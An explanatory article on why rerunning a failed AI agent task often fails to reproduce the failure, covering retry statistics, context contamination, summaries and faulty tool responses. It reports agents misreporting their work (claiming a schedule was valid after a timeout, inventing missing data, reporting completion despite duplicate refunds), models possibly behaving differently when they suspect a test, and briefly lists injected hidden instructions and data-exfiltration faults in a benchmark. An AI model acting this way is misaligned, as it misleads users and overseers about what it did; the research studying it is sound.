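The figure for a whole benchmark is the average over its tasks. Each denominator is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. The first numerator counts the picks that contain only failures, and the second counts those that contain only successes.

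Suppose the refund agent gets a request right in seven of ten runs. There are 120 ways to pick three of these runs. Only one pick contains no successes, so pass@3, the estimated chance that at least one of three runs succeeds, is 99%. Thirty-five picks contain only successes, so pass^3, the estimated chance that all three succeed, is 29%. An engineer who retries up to three times will almost certainly see a success, even though three customers who make the same request will probably not all get the right refund.

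At temperature 1, DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of the tasks in an average run. The chance that at least one of five runs solved a randomly chosen task (pass@5) was 52.9%, and the chance that all five did (pass^5) was 15.5%. The chance that five runs included both a success and a failure was therefore 37.4%. On such tasks, a rerun can succeed after a failure even if nothing has been fixed.

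The odds of success differ widely from task to task, as they did for the failures that Luan and colleagues reran. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, pass@5 would be 88% and pass^5 would be less than 1%. An evaluator has to repeat a particular task to find out what to expect from rerunning it.

Retrying also helped at temperature 0. At that setting, Devstral-2 gained 24.9 points from one attempt to five, the largest such gain in the study.

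Newer and stronger models show the same gap. In *AeroCopilotBench*, the best model, GPT-5.6-sol, succeeded in 72.6% of runs but had a pass^3 of only 53.4%. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on long office tasks in real business software, resetting the software before each run. Taking the best of three attempts raised four models' scores by about 8 points on average, although these scores include partial credit. To show why long tasks are so fragile, Shi and colleagues calculate that an agent with an independent 95% chance of passing each of 12 checkpoints would complete the whole task only 54% of the time.

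### Which parts of a run stay the same

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) compared individual tool calls to find out where runs differ. Six models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B) each carried out 19 office tasks ten times at temperature 1, for 1,140 runs in total. The simulated tools always gave the same response to the same call.

The agents mostly called the same tools in the same order. The tool sequences of two runs had an average similarity of 0.87, where 1 means identical. The arguments, meaning the values the agent passes to a tool, varied more, with an average similarity of 0.69. They varied most when the request was vague, such as one for help preparing for tomorrow's meetings. When two runs differed, the first difference came within the first two calls in 60% of cases.

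For combinations of model and task with more stable tool sequences, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% for the others. The stability of the arguments made no significant difference to correctness, and Yagubyan calls variation in arguments benign.

That conclusion may hold only for tasks like these, where many of the differences were in wording, date format or capitalization, such as looking up "alice" instead of "Alice". In the refund case, both runs call the order lookup and then the payment tool, and the only error is in one argument, which is $120 instead of $90. A monitor that compared only tool names would miss it.

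The simulated cockpit in *AeroCopilotBench* always responds in the same way to the same sequence of actions, so the mixed results in 268 of its 876 model-task pairs must have started with the models. *AeroCopilotBench* sorts 557 failed runs by four models (Qwen3.7-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B) by type of error. The most common type, at 54.4%, was inconsistency, in which the agent left out a step that it had carried out in another run of the same kind of emergency, or changed a correct setting to a wrong one, without giving a reason.

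### An agent can be consistently wrong

Even if inconsistent behaviour is a warning sign, consistent behaviour does not prove that an agent is right. Mehta tested the link between consistency and correctness in 8,000 runs, published in 2026. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered 200 questions ten times at temperature 0.7. The questions came from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs.

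Models were more accurate when they behaved more consistently. When a model used at most two different sequences of actions in its ten runs of a question, it was right 82% to 87% of the time, depending on the model. With four or more sequences, it was right 41% to 65% of the time. Part of this gap arises because easy questions lead to both consistent behaviour and correct answers.

The pattern did not hold on hard questions. In 61 cases a model behaved consistently on a hard question, and automatic scoring marked 52 of those answers wrong. About 30% of the 52 were correct but worded differently from the official answer, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul". That leaves about 36 real errors among the 61 cases. Mehta defined hard questions as those the four models together got right less than 40% of the time, so a high share of errors was expected, and the figure cannot be used to estimate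 how often consistent agents are wrong in general.

Across all 200 questions, Mehta checked how often an answer was right when three runs agreed on it. About 12% of these unanimous answers counted as wrong for Llama, Claude and GPT-5, and about 27% for Gemini, though some of these will be correct answers worded differently. Three matching runs are therefore weak evidence that an answer is correct. For the same reason, taking the majority answer of three runs instead of a single answer improved accuracy by two points at most.

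More consistent models are also more likely to repeat their errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved consistently on 61% of the questions it got wrong, compared with 25% for Llama. An engineer who reruns one of Claude's errors will probably see it again, which at least makes it easier to investigate. Llama's errors are more likely to disappear on a rerun without being fixed.

In a smaller test with 20 questions and five runs of each, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at temperature 0 followed the same sequence of actions in all five runs of each question. It got 85% of the answers right, the same as at temperature 0.7.

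## How can a change of context bring a failure back?

A model's next choice depends on everything in its context, so an agent can handle a request well in one context and badly in another. An engineer who reruns a failed task usually pastes the user's request into a new session, which lacks most of the text the model read before it failed.

Suppose the shop's refund agent makes a mistake at the end of a long chat. The customer has asked about three orders, and the agent has already looked up the wrong one and apologised. The program has replaced the first half of the chat with a summary. A note saved last month lists the customer's old payment card. The next day, the engineer opens an empty chat and types "Please refund my coat."

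Each missing piece could have changed what the model did. With three orders in a long conversation, it had three order numbers to choose from. The earlier mistake left a wrong order number in the context. The saved note included a card, so the model could skip looking one up. The summary may have stated a guess as fact, so the model had no reason to check it. The engineer's wording is also clearer than a customer's request for "the money for the other thing". If a colleague has rewritten the payment tool's description since the failure, the model may fill in the amount differently.

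### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model does worse after reading its own errors. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. In every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. An answer counted as correct if the model had added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. An early mistake therefore could not lower later scores through arithmetic alone.

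The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models stayed more accurate in long conversations, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models are trained to write the most likely continuation, and after many mistakes another mistake is likely.

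Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because they did not refer back to those answers while reasoning. An agent often has to refer back to earlier steps, so reasoning may not protect it in the same way.

A rerun starts at turn 1, where all but the smallest models were almost perfect, so it reveals very little about turn 100.

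### A model of retrying after a failure

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, turns this idea into a formula, the Context-Contaminated Restart Model. A task has T steps, and an attempt succeeds only if every step does. In a clean context, each step fails with probability ε₀. If an attempt fails, its text stays in the context, and each step of the next attempt fails with a higher probability, ε₁. The chances of completing the task are then:

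$$p_0 = (1-\varepsilon_0)^T \qquad\qquad p_1 = (1-\varepsilon_1)^T$$

For a coding agent, Yang arrives at T = 8 steps, with an error rate per step of ε₀ = 0.034 in a clean context and ε₁ = 0.239 when a failed attempt is still in the context. The probability that the whole attempt succeeds is therefore about 76% (0.966⁸) in a clean context and about 11% (0.761⁸) with the failed attempt still there.

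A series of K attempts fails only if the first attempt and all K − 1 retries fail. The probability of at least one success is therefore:

$$P(\text{success within } K) = 1-(1-p_0)(1-p_1)^{K-1}$$

If the agent starts every retry with a clean context, p₀ replaces p₁.

| Attempts allowed | Clean restart each time | Failed attempts stay in the context |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 76% |
| 2 | 94% | 79% |
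| 3 | 99% | 81% |

If these numbers were right, a customer who asked again in the same chat after the agent failed would have an 11% chance of success. The engineer, trying the request in an empty chat, would have a 76% chance of seeing it succeed and reporting that the agent now works.

The formula is correct, but the evidence for the numbers is weak. They come from Verdent, a coding agent that solved 76.1% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Verified at the first attempt and 81.2% within three. Yang reported that the model fits the data with an error below 0.001, but a close fit was almost guaranteed because Yang chose p₁ to make the formula give 81.2%. The figure of eight steps does not come from Verdent's runs.

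Differences in task difficulty explain Verdent's results just as well. Suppose an agent can never solve 19% of the tasks and has a 94% chance of solving each of the others on any attempt. It will solve 76% of all tasks at the first attempt and 81% within three, even if nothing carries over between attempts. Yang's comparison with USEagent, another coding agent, supports this explanation. USEagent solved 33.2% of its tasks at the first attempt and 49.5% within five independent attempts. If all tasks had been equally hard, it would have solved 86.7% within five. Yang attributes this shortfall to differences in task difficulty, but does not rule out the same cause for Verdent's smaller shortfall.

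Yang also recommends always clearing the context before a retry. This advice follows from the assumption that ε₁ is larger than ε₀, meaning that a visible failure always hurts the retry. Several experiments have since tested that assumption.

### Does it help to see the failed attempt?

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, studied six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Each had to choose among four actions, one of which was a tool call that would fail. Once the context contained the failed call and its error message, the probability of choosing that call rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Most of the increase came from the text of the call itself, whatever message followed it, which fits models' tendency to copy what they have just read.

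So far, this supports Yang. But when Gumaan deleted the failed attempt and let the models start again, they repeated the failed call more often than under any other treatment. The deletion restored exactly the context that had produced the failure, and because the software always took the most likely token, the models made the same call again. Replacing the call with a short description of what had gone wrong worked better.

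These models are far smaller than those in commercial agents, but larger ones repeat themselves too. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports that Gemini-3-Flash, when it planned one step at a time, repeated a call with the same arguments in 30% to 45% of tasks on two question-answering benchmarks.

Showing a mid-sized model its earlier failure seems to help slightly, if at all, on real work. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had gpt-5.4-mini try to fix 75 bugs in real Python projects, with six attempts at each. They collected 181 failed attempts and retried each from the original files. Plain retries fixed 54 of them, and retries that included a shortened transcript of the failed attempt fixed 71, but the difference was not statistically significant. Retries that included earlier test results also broke something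 else in the program more often, which Ye and colleagues noticed only when they ran each project's full set of tests.

Ye and colleagues also tested telling agents only that an earlier attempt had failed. This notice made no significant difference, although it came with a 7.1-point lower success rate for the larger gpt-5.4. Luan and colleagues gave their agents a similar notice when they reran failed web tasks, so the notice may have lowered the agents' success rate a little or not at all.

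The newest comparison goes clearly against Yang's assumption. In *LEAF*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models control a simulated robot arm in 40 tasks, each with a hidden trap. In one, a key turns only counterclockwise. In another, a card is too thin for the gripper to pick up from above, so the robot has to slide it to the edge of a board first. In 34 tasks, the team reset the scene after a failed attempt but kept the trap, and the model tried again either with its full history or as a fresh agent with no memory. GPT-6 Astra succeeded within three attempts in 86% of cases with its history and 62% without it. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 79% and 58%.

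Xie and colleagues designed these tasks so that repeating the first strategy would fail, and only the history contained a clue to the trap. The tasks are therefore unusually favourable to keeping the history. In contrast, a stale order number in a customer chat can only mislead the agent. Whether ε₁ is above or below ε₀ depends on what the failed attempt left behind, so a clean rerun can make the agent look more or less reliable than it is.

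### The same error in a different place

The program around the model determines how error messages are presented to it, and updating that program can change an agent's behaviour even if the model, the tool and the error stay the same. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, measured this with 13 open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. They used software that produces identical text for identical input, so random sampling could not have caused any of the differences in behaviour.

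The right response to an error depends on its kind. An agent should try again if a service is briefly unavailable, fill in an argument if it is empty, and stop and tell the user if it lacks permission. Woo and colleagues wrote one sentence of advice for each kind of error and delivered it in several ways. Two of these kept the failed call and its result in the conversation. One added the advice to the end of the tool's error message, and the other put it in a new user message that also restated the error. The new message led to more correct actions in five of seven smaller models and five of six larger ones.

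Other versions deleted the failed call and its result, so they changed the history as well as the presentation. When an error could not be fixed, Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped in 95% of cases if Woo and colleagues left the conversation unchanged. It stopped in 2% if they deleted the failed exchange and added the error and advice to the user's earlier message, and in 100% if they kept the exchange and put the same text in a new message. Deletion was probably not the main cause of the drop, because across all the models, deleting the exchange but using a new message worked nearly as well as keeping it.

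Woo and colleagues also tested their method on a coding agent whose data service refused access. Two Qwen models invented the missing results in five of 12 runs when they received the ordinary error messages, but reported the problem in all 12 when the error was restated in a new message. Six tasks per model is a small sample, but an engineer who tried to reproduce such a failure in a program that formats errors differently could easily miss it.

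### Who made the claim?

A model's response to a wrong statement also depends on who appears to have made it. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and asked the model to check its work. They repeated the test with the same claim, word for word, in a user message, a tool response or a block of stored memory. Models pointed out the error more often when it was outside their own reasoning. The rate rose by 23 to 93 percentage points, and the increase was significant in 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject.

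Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning made little difference, so reading it twice doesn't by itself explain the rise. But each combination had only 30 tasks, and the models are from 2025 or earlier. The measure was also whether the model named the error. Final answers changed much less, because the models often worked out the right result without mentioning the wrong step.

In a follow-up test, Qwen2.5-72B adopted a false claim from its stored memory in only 3.3% of cases, but the figure rose to 70% when the prompt told it to treat the memory as true and not to verify it. An outdated card in a customer's saved notes may therefore be harmless under one set of instructions but cause wrong refunds under another, and a rerun with empty memory tests neither case.

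### When a summary replaces the conversation

Long-running agents eventually fill their context window. The program running the agent then replaces the older messages with a summary written by a model. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) points out that the summary is a new text in a different voice, which can change what seems settled and how careful the agent should be.

Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, compared how an agent acts when given a summary and when given the original messages. The agent used the model MiniMax-M3 and worked in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. At 590 points where the agent's program had written a summary, they restored the apps to the same state and let the agent continue several times with the summary and several times with the original messages. With the summary, the agent's first action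 was about 11 percentage points more likely to run into an error. The agent also repeated more of its earlier calls, apparently to recover information that the summary had lost or obscured.

The effect on consistency matters most to anyone who relies on reruns. As Min and colleagues reduced the space for context, the gap widened between pass@2 (at least one of two runs succeeds) and pass^2 (both succeed). On some tasks, the agent went from succeeding every time to succeeding only sometimes. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) found the same pattern with GPT-5.6 Luna. A small number of summaries did most of the damage. Because a new run produces a new summary, the summary that caused the original failure may never appear again.

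What the summary omits can also affect whether the agent fails. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) reports an experiment in which deleting all of an agent's earlier reasoning lowered its score from 0.872 to 0.675, while keeping just the latest reasoning preserved the full score. When the experimenters hid an error message that the agent had already received, the agent ran another command and got the same error.

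A summary can also be wrong about what the agent has done. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, studied 319 cases in which an agent had saved a wrong value while filling in a grid, such as a weekly plan. They froze each case and let gpt-5.5 or claude-sonnet-5 take over. When they rewrote the history to show that the agent had saved the correct value, but left the wrong one in the grid, the new model's accuracy on the next few unfinished entries fell from 50% to 44%. When they instead kept the error in the history and added a truthful note with the correct value, accuracy was 66%, compared with 51% for an empty note of the same length.

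The two edits differed in source as well as truth, since one was a message from the user and the other was a record of the agent's own action. In a second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues also changed the apps' data. After an agent had written to a database in AppWorld, they either kept or undid the change, and showed the next model a message that the write had succeeded or failed. When they had undone the change, the false success message lowered the share of completed tasks to 28%, compared with 45% for the true failure message. When they had kept it, the success message was true and raised the share from 38% to 49%.

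The refund agent could easily run into such a mismatch. It might write in its summary that it refunded the customer correctly, while the payment system still shows a $120 refund that should have been $90. When the engineer reverses the payment and opens an empty chat, the records and the conversation agree again, so the rerun cannot test how the agent handles the mismatch.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading a failed run's transcript can't show that something in the history caused the failure. To find out, an engineer has to restore the same state, change only the suspected part of the history, and let the agent continue. They add that restoring a state is easy to get wrong, and that Min and colleagues did not measure whether their restored apps matched the originals.

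### Small edits to instructions and tools

In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) made controlled changes to four parts of the context: the user's request, the written procedures, information carried over from earlier work, and the descriptions of the tools. In each part, they removed something useful, added something irrelevant or inserted an error. They tested ten models on 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, which covers work in banking, consulting and law, and 25 from Toolathlon, the benchmark whose runs Lee analysed. Every model performed worse on both after the changes. The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon.

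The most harmful change depended on the kind of work. In five models that Xu and colleagues examined more closely, altered procedures hurt performance most on APEX-Agents, while missing information in the user's request hurt it most on Toolathlon. An agent could still succeed when information was missing by asking for it. In one APEX-Agents task about a company takeover, the notes carried over from earlier work lacked a figure needed for the calculation, and the agent had to notice the gap and request the number.

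Xu and colleagues also compared different edits to the tools for one model, Hunyuan-3-High. Rewriting a tool's description lowered the success rate by 21.1 percentage points. Adding a tool that did not exist lowered it by 4.3 points, and removing a real one lowered it by 5.3. One rewritten description stated that a file-reading tool could open only certain types of file. The tool still worked, so the agent never received an error showing that the description was wrong. An agent can more easily notice a missing tool and work around it.

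This explanation is plausible, but the groups were very small. The three drops were net losses of about four runs out of 19, one out of 23 and one out of 19. Each agent also ran each task only once. The result is a good reason to save the exact tool descriptions from a failed run, but it does not show that small edits are generally worse than large ones.

### A rerun can look like a test

The engineer's rerun may also differ from the original in a way nobody intended. The customer is called "Test User", the chat has no history, and the payment tool replies that it is in sandbox mode. A model could infer that it is being tested and check the order more carefully than it would for a real customer. It could also take less care because no money is at stake. Either way, the rerun would not reliably show how it behaves in the shop.

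Reading the model's reasoning is only a partial check, because a model need not write down everything that affects its choices. Xu and colleagues read the reasoning from 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed after an edit, on cases where it had succeeded without one. In 27 of them, the model never mentioned that anything might be wrong, and it didn't suspect in any of the 30 that someone had altered its instructions, notes or tools. But because all 30 runs failed, they can't show whether suspicion helped the model in runs that succeeded. A model could also suspect a test without suspecting that its inputs had been altered. A more direct check is to run the same case several times with realistic names and tool responses and several times with obvious signs of a test, then compare the results.

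### Are stronger models less sensitive to context?

The results of Xu and colleagues give limited support to the idea that these problems will fade as models improve. The three most capable of their ten models, GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi-K3, lost on average less than half as much of their score as the others. But across all ten, the link between capability and robustness was weak and not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are one point apart on the capability index used in the study, yet on APEX-Agents V4-Pro lost 4.4% of its score and V4-Flash lost 46.6%. Claude Opus 5, the highest-ranked of the ten, still lost 15.8%.

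In the robot experiments by Xie and colleagues, which include newer models, the strongest models depended heavily on context. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 24 points higher when it could read its earlier attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5's was 21 points higher. An engineer who tested them in a fresh session would have underestimated both on these tasks, but could overestimate them on a task where the history contains a false summary or an outdated card number.

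## How can a change in tool responses bring a failure back?

A tool can respond differently to the same call even if the agent, its instructions and the request stay the same. In the refund story, the agent refunded whatever total the order lookup returned. The same behavior caused the failure in the first run but did no harm in the second.

### What a later rerun meets

Many unusual tool responses disappear before anyone investigates.

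| Kind of response | What the agent received when it failed | What a rerun the next day probably meets |
|---|---|---|
| Changed data | A correct record that someone has since edited | The edited record |
| Data not ready | A notice that the data has yet to arrive | The complete data |
| Rate limit | A refusal because of too many requests | A normal response |
| Timeout | No response within the time allowed | A normal response |
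| Changed format | A renamed or missing field | The same new format |
| Stale data | An old value with no warning | The current value |
| Contradiction | Different values from two tools | Agreement, if one tool was only behind |
| Empty result | An empty list with no error | The missing entries, if they were only late |

Among changes in tool responses, a new format is the most likely to still be present in the rerun, because it stays until someone adapts the agent or the tool. Most other changes depend on timing or on how busy a service is. Testing can also create a new problem, such as the rate limit that Luan and colleagues hit in a replay.

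Delays in data can be routine. *RecSys Factory* (2026) describes agents that help maintain recommender systems, with records from two developer accounts over 78 days. One command, which checked whether a portion of data was ready, succeeded only 58.7% of the time because the data had often not arrived yet. An agent that ignores a failed check and carries on will fail before the data arrives and succeed afterwards.

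### Visible errors and plausible wrong data

A timeout or an error code tells the agent that something went wrong. A stale total looks like any other total. To compare how agents handle the two, Mazumder and Lia built AgentCheck, which changes one tool response at a time:

1. The agent carries out a task with its real tools, and AgentCheck records every response. This is the clean run.
2. The agent repeats the task. AgentCheck returns the recorded responses, except for one that it replaces with a fault. If the agent then makes a call that is not in the recording, the call goes to the live tool.
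3. The developer can add a mitigation, such as an automatic retry, and run the agent again with the same fault.

In one test with a visible error, Llama 3.3 70B had to check a cron expression, which sets when a computer runs a recurring job. In the clean run, the checking tool returned a verdict and the agent reported it. In the second run, the call timed out and the agent got no verdict, but it told the user that the schedule was valid and that it had created the job.

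One AgentCheck test of plausible wrong data asked for the most recent figure for India's current population. AgentCheck replaced the tool's 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion with the 2011 census figure of about 1.21 billion, and the tool response still included the year. Llama and two agents based on Gemini 2.5 Flash presented the 2011 figure as current. DeepSeek-V4-Pro noted that the census was out of date and added a 2024 estimate, and GPT-4.1 mini also gave a 2024 figure. A user who reran the question with the normal tool response would get the right answer from all five agents, including the three that had ignored the year.

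AgentCheck has 12 types of fault, with ten scenarios for each:

- **Execution:** a timeout, a server error, a refused permission or a changed field.
- **Data quality:** an outdated value, conflicting values, an answer to a different question, or an empty result without an error.
- **Security:** hidden instructions in a response or in a tool's description, a planted false fact, or an instruction to send user data to an attacker.

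Fixed rules determine whether the agent passes. After a timeout, for example, it must acknowledge the problem and not invent a result. The five agents used four models, because Gemini ran in two programs.

| Agent | Execution (of 40) | Data quality (of 40) | Security (of 40) | Total (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39 | 29 | 37 | 105 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, either program | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
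| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 15 | 35 | 89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26 | 13 | 38 | 77 |

Every agent did worst on data quality. Together, the agents passed 92% of the execution scenarios and the same share of the security scenarios, but fewer than half of the data-quality scenarios. Mazumder and Lia wrote all the data-quality scenarios themselves and say readers should treat these findings as a hypothesis. Most of the models are also from 2025 or earlier.

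### What a retry can repair

Mazumder and Lia then tried several mitigations on Llama, the weakest agent. An automatic retry raised its score on timeouts from 3 of 10 to 10 of 10. On stale data, Llama passed 4 of 10 scenarios with no mitigation and 3 or 4 with each mitigation. A retry starts when a call returns an error, and a stale value doesn't produce one. Mazumder and Lia suggest that the program around the agent should check timestamps instead.

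The agent got a perfect score on timeouts, but the injected timeout affected only one call, so the retry received the real response. Retrying also raised the score on refused permissions from 3 to 10, although an agent that really lacks permission would normally get the same refusal again. These results show that a retry works when the problem has already gone away, but not that the agent has learned to handle an error that persists.

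AgentCheck reports "fix confirmed" if every check that failed in the faulted run passes in the mitigated run. This verdict rests on one mitigated run, so the agent can pass by luck. If an agent mishandles a particular timeout in 60% of runs, AgentCheck has a 40% chance of confirming a mitigation that does nothing. The rule also doesn't cover checks that passed in the faulted run, so AgentCheck can confirm a mitigation that solves one problem and creates another.

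The published scores suggest that chance may affect whether an agent passes. Mazumder and Lia give two sets of results for Llama without any mitigation, one from the comparison of agents and one from the test of mitigations. Llama passed five refused-permission scenarios in the first set and three in the second. Where the tool answered a different question, it passed one scenario in the first set and three in the second. A difference in setup might explain these changes. A repeat of 36 scenarios also gave identical results, so the variation may affect only some cases. But a developer can't tell from a single mitigated run whether their case is one that varies.

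Mazumder and Lia state that a confirmation covers one fault in one scenario. Even for that fault, a developer would need several runs with the mitigation and several without it to estimate how much the failure rate fell.

### Can stronger agents notice bad data?

In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer models on ToolMaze, a benchmark with 270 simulated tools. Each of its 400 tasks has one version without faults and four with them, for a total of 2,000 test cases. A fault is either a visible error or corrupted data in a normal-looking response, and it either affects a single call or lasts for the rest of the run. In some tasks, the agent can switch to another tool if one fails. In others, it has no alternative, and the right response to a lasting fault is to stop and report the problem.

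Zhu and colleagues ran the tests with a standard prompt, then again with one that warned the agent about faulty tools and told it to check whether returned data made sense. The table shows the share of tasks completed correctly for two of the models.

| Fault | Claude Sonnet 4.6, standard | Claude Sonnet 4.6, warned | Gemini 3.1 Pro, standard | Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 76% | 71% | 69% |
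| Visible error, one call | 49% | 76% | 60% | 65% |
| Visible error, lasting | 27% | 40% | 30% | 43% |
| Corrupted data, one call | 6% | 28% | 7% | 43% |
| Corrupted data, lasting | 6% | 25% | 9% | 34% |

When corrupted data affected only one call, the agent could have obtained the correct data by calling the tool again, but Claude succeeded in only 6% of tasks with the standard prompt. If an engineer reran those tasks after the tool had recovered, Claude would succeed about 77% of the time, but it would be just as likely to accept corrupted data the next time the tool returned it.

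The warning helped a lot, which suggests that the models could often recognise bad data but didn't check for it. Even with the warning, the nine models' recovery rate was on average 37 percentage points lower for corrupted data than for visible errors. In one smart-home task, an agent passed a corrupted value straight to the tool that adjusts the temperature.

These corrupted responses were also easier to detect than many real ones. Zhu and colleagues had a language model generate them and instructed it to make the fault obvious from common sense or basic logic. A response might give a count of ten with an empty list, or Tokyo's weather when the agent had asked for Beijing's. The refund agent had no such clue, because two items at $90 and $30 do add up to $120. It could have found the mistake only by reading the order again or comparing it with another source.

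Zhu and colleagues also compared six open-weight models of different sizes. With a tenfold increase in size, normal task success rose by about 18 points, but recovery from faults rose by only 5 points. Six models from several developers are too few to establish a general law, but the comparison gives no reason to expect a larger model alone to solve the problem.

### When the right response is to admit that data is missing

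*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested seven models on single calls to 16 simulated tools, for a total of 15,456 cases. The models succeeded in 97.9% of unchanged cases. Their success rate fell to 45.5% with changes to the data the tool returned, 68.8% with changes to the information about whether the call had worked, 77.3% with changes to the user's request, and 91.8% with changes to the tool's name or description.

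Models did worst when part of the returned evidence was missing, succeeding 14.2% of the time. But some of these tasks may have been impossible. A person who checked 60 of them judged that the response contained enough to recover the answer at least partly in 41 cases, but in only seven of the 20 most heavily altered ones. A model had to give the original answer to succeed, so one that correctly reported missing data would still have failed.

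AgentCheck, by contrast, passes an agent that acknowledges the problem. The same behaviour could therefore score well on one benchmark and badly on the other. Both support the conclusion that agents handle faulty data badly, but their percentages measure different things. For a refund agent, stopping to ask is usually better than guessing, so AgentCheck's rule is closer to what a shop would want.

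Zheng and colleagues also combined pairs of faults. With moderate changes, the average success rate was 44.8%, compared with 62.1% for the harder fault of each pair on its own. AgentCheck injects only one fault at a time. During a real outage, an agent may get a timeout from one tool and stale data from another, so passing a separate test for each fault doesn't show that it can handle both together.

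### When the action worked but the tool reported an error

A tool can complete an action even when the agent receives an error. Suppose the payment service refunds $90, but its response gets lost and the agent receives a timeout. If the agent calls the tool again, the customer may get a second refund, for a total of $180.

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested a program that checks after an unclear error whether the action has already taken effect. The program sends the call again only if the action appears not to have taken effect.

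The study used a simulator with two tasks. In one, the agent had to activate a customer's account and send a welcome message. In the other, it had to record an invoice. The simulator sometimes reported a timeout after an action had started, showed an update late, completed only part of an action, or produced a conflict with another change. The main experiment had 300 runs, 25 for each combination of task, fault level and method.

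At the highest fault level, checking first reduced the share of runs with duplicate actions from 72% to 20% on the account task and from 76% to 20% on the invoice task. The agent that didn't check still completed the invoice task in 96% of runs, so an evaluator who looked only at the final result would have missed most of the duplicates.

The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because the other agent was instructed to retry without checking. An agent without that instruction might have checked on its own. In a smaller test on the account task, Mansoor and colleagues also tried a version that checked but never retried. It completed about 80% of tasks and produced duplicates in 20% of runs, while the version that could retry completed 72% and produced duplicates in 28%. The difference may be due to chance, but it is not evidence that retrying helped. All of these results come from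 one small model, Gemini Flash-Lite.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran a much larger experiment, with nine models and 25,930 runs in simulated services for billing, email and other work. Li told the agents to carry out every action exactly once. When an action had succeeded but its confirmation was lost, the strongest models almost always checked before retrying and produced duplicates in 0.5% of runs, compared with 18% for the weaker models.

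Checking whether a request took effect doesn't help if the request is still on its way. In that situation, even the strongest models produced duplicates in 56% of runs. They checked, found nothing, and sent the request again, and then both requests took effect. When the network delivered a single request twice, duplicates occurred in 74% of runs. The agent received an ordinary success message and had no reason to check.

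Li proves that checking cannot fully solve this. Suppose one request is lost and another is only delayed. Until the delayed request takes effect, every check gives the same result in both cases. An agent that eventually retries the lost request will therefore also retry the delayed one if the delay is long enough. Waiting solves the problem only if the agent knows the longest possible delay.

The service can prevent duplicate actions with an idempotency key, a label that the agent attaches to a request. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the first result instead of repeating the action. When Li made every service accept such keys, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Agents reported that they had completed the task in 90% of the runs with duplicates.

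A retry can also turn out well by luck. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models a timeout followed by a lookup that found nothing. The original request might have failed, might still be running, or might have succeeded without showing up yet. Retrying with the original key is safe in all three cases, while retrying with a different key works in the first and creates a duplicate in the other two.

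The prompt also showed an invalid key. When Liu and colleagues called it a "Candidate recovery key", GPT-5.6 Luna chose the correct key in 10 of 40 decisions and the invalid one in 11. Luna chose correctly in 39 of 40 decisions when they called it an "Alternative key string". Two related models, Sol and Terra, always chose correctly. If an engineer tested one of Luna's 11 wrong decisions and the original request had happened to fail, the retry would succeed and the mistake would go unnoticed.

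### The first run changes the second

Rerunning a whole task is riskier than retrying a single call. The new run usually has no record of the first, including any refund already on its way. It is also likely to create a new idempotency key, which the payment service will treat as a new request. If the payment tool is live, an engineer who reruns a refund to see whether it works may pay the customer twice.

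A rerun can also succeed because the first run changed what the tools return. Suppose the first run created a customer record and then failed while sending the welcome message. The second run finds the record, skips that step and sends the message. Or suppose the refund went through but the agent received a timeout. On the rerun, the agent reads that the shop has already refunded the order and correctly does nothing. Neither rerun tests how the agent handles the original situation.

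Changed data can also make a rerun fail after the original problem has gone, for example because an order is already closed or a username is already taken. To avoid both errors, the engineer has to restore the data to its state before the first run. That is easy in a simulator, but nobody can take back an email that a customer has read. AgentCheck has the same difficulty, because its clean run makes real tool calls. Mazumder and Lia therefore intend it for tools that only read data or for a sandbox.

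### How realistic are injected faults?

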